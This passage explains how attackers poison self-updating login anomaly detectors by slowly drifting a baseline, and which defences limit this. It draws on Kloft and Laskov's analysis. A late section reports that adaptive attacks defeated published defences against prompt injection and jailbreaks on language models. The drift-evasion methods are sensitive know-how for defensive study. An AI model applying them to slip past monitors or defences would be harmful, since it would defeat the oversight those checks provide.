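In the example, each session adds 20/100 = 0.2 files to the average, so the thief needs 300 sessions. If the detector keeps all its history, each new event counts for less than the one before, and i hostile events move the centre by at most about

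r × ln(1 + i/n)

A shift of 3r then takes about 100 × (e³ − 1), or 1,900 sessions. The gap widens quickly as the distance grows:

| Shift needed | Hostile events, all history kept | Hostile events, window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 172 | 100 |
| 2r | 639 | 200 |
| 3r | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5r | 14,741 | 500 |

The window formula assumes that the detector removes an average event whenever it adds a new one. Kloft and Laskov found that the detector is also not secure if it instead removes the oldest event, a random event, or the event most similar to the new one.

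They also tried hiding 20 kinds of attack in real web traffic, using a detector that had learned from 250 ordinary requests. The attacker never had to replace more than 35 per cent of those requests. These attacks were easy to hide because they started only slightly outside the limit.

### An attacker with a limited share of the events

So far the thief has produced every event. If the owner is active too, the owner's sessions pull the average back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the events and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. A hostile event pushes the centre outwards by r/n. A normal event pulls it back by D × r/n on average, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The two balance when

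ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν / (1 − ν)

On average, the centre never moves further than this, however long the attack lasts. A thief responsible for 5 per cent of the sessions can raise the average by about one file. Raising it by 20 files takes half of the sessions, and raising it by the full 60 takes 75 per cent.

The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting the owner's sessions. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial, because once the centre has moved far enough, some normal events fall outside the radius. The detector then rejects those events, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attacker can move it much faster. The 75 per cent figure alone therefore understates the risk.

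Their remedy is to monitor the false positive rate. If it rises above a limit α, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the baseline and stops the detector from learning for a while. The average shift then stays below

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this comes to 0.058 radii, slightly more than the 0.053 from the simpler formula.

Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 kinds of web attack was used. They simulated one that required 15.2 per cent by their calculation, and it failed when the attacker controlled 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 per cent.

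It is hard for an attacker to produce fifteen per cent of the traffic to a busy website, but much easier to dominate one person's baseline. The median Telenor user logged in twice in a year, so a thief who also logs in twice supplies half the account's history. The limit on the attacker's share therefore protects baselines that many people contribute to, but gives little protection to rarely used accounts.

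### Following real change

A detector that keeps all its history resists drift well, but some detectors use a window of recent sessions because honest people change too. Suppose an employee with 1,000 sessions on record takes on new duties, and their true average rises from 100 files to 110. If the detector keeps everything, its average takes another 1,000 sessions to get halfway, to 105. With a window of the last 100 sessions, it takes 50.

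A longer window slows the attacker, but it also makes the detector slower to adapt when an honest employee's habits change. With a window of 1,000, the thief needs 3,000 sessions instead of 300. The detector, however, takes 500 sessions to get halfway to the employee's new average, and it may raise false alarms throughout. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. The right size depends on how often people's habits change and how many events an intruder could produce unnoticed, and an operator is unlikely to know the second number.

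### Defences against drift

A detector can learn in batches instead of after every event. Kloft and Laskov propose holding new data for a period such as 24 hours and using it to estimate the false positive rate before the detector learns from it. The delay also gives staff time to remove events that turn out to be hostile. Quarantining flagged events, as Ghantasala and colleagues do, would not stop the thief in the example, because each session stays within the limit.

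Their design also triggers a review of the system when the overall distribution of anomaly scores changes from one period to the next. This could reveal a large campaign, but a slow drift in one account would hardly affect the overall distribution. Comparing neighbouring periods can also miss gradual changes, just as the sensor test can miss small position shifts.

Comparing the current baseline with a much older one avoids that weakness. If the thief holds one session a day, the average rises by only 1.4 files a week, but after 200 days it is 40 files, or 2r, above the old baseline. An honest employee with new duties could produce the same difference, so it doesn't prove theft, but it gives the operator a reason to ask about the change, which the moving baseline alone never would.

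Evidence that a change in behaviour is legitimate should come from a source the intruder cannot write to, such as a personnel record that shows a change of role. Comparing the account with colleagues' accounts can also help. If 50 equally active accountants share a role baseline and a thief controls one of their accounts, that account makes up 2 per cent of the shared average, enough to move it by about 0.4 files. The account's own baseline may have risen to 160, but the role's baseline would still be close to 100. The comparison would also flag an accountant who has always downloaded more than the others, so it works better as a reason for review than as a reason to block.

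Attackers can turn some of these defences against the operator. Kloft and Laskov mention *red herring* attacks, in which the attacker sends junk that sets off false alarms, perhaps until the operator switches the detector off. If false alarms also stop the detector from learning, an attacker might use similar junk to freeze the baseline. Honest users whose habits then changed would trigger still more alarms.

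### Testing against an attacker who knows the check

Testing a check on old attacks does little to show how well it will work against an attacker who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences meant to protect language models from planted instructions and from prompts designed to get around their safety training. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of them. A login check is a different kind of system, but its published detection rate can mislead for the same reason if the attackers in the test did not try to avoid detection.

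Research on image classifiers had reached this point earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how it works. If the defence changes afterwards, the tester has to design a new attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is only a sanity check. It adds that if an adaptive attack does no better than an unaware one, the tester probably chose a poor attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that many academic evaluations still used attacks that did not adapt.

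Reporting each attack's success rate separately can understate the risk. Suppose three attacks each get past a check on 30 of 100 accounts, with no overlap between them. Each attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can try all three gets past the check on 90 accounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each case by the attack that works best on it.

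Several tests of behavioural checks used attackers who adapted only partly. Telenor's simulated "targeted" attackers, for example, lacked the personal detail that a buyer of a stolen profile gets, so the real takeovers in that study are a better guide. The test of PIPES was more demanding because the attacker could learn from each failure.

Keeping the check secret is a poor substitute for such a test. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows both the detector and its current baseline, since someone who can watch the same traffic can work out roughly the same baseline. An infostealer gives its operator a similar view of one person's habits.

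A failed adaptive attack shows only that one attacker failed. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments alone cannot establish security, because a defender has to worry about what could happen as well as what usually does. Their proofs cover every possible sequence of hostile events, but only for one simple detector and an attacker whose share of the events is known. An operator who relies on such a proof has to check that share, for instance by measuring how much of an account's recent history comes from devices the owner has confirmed.
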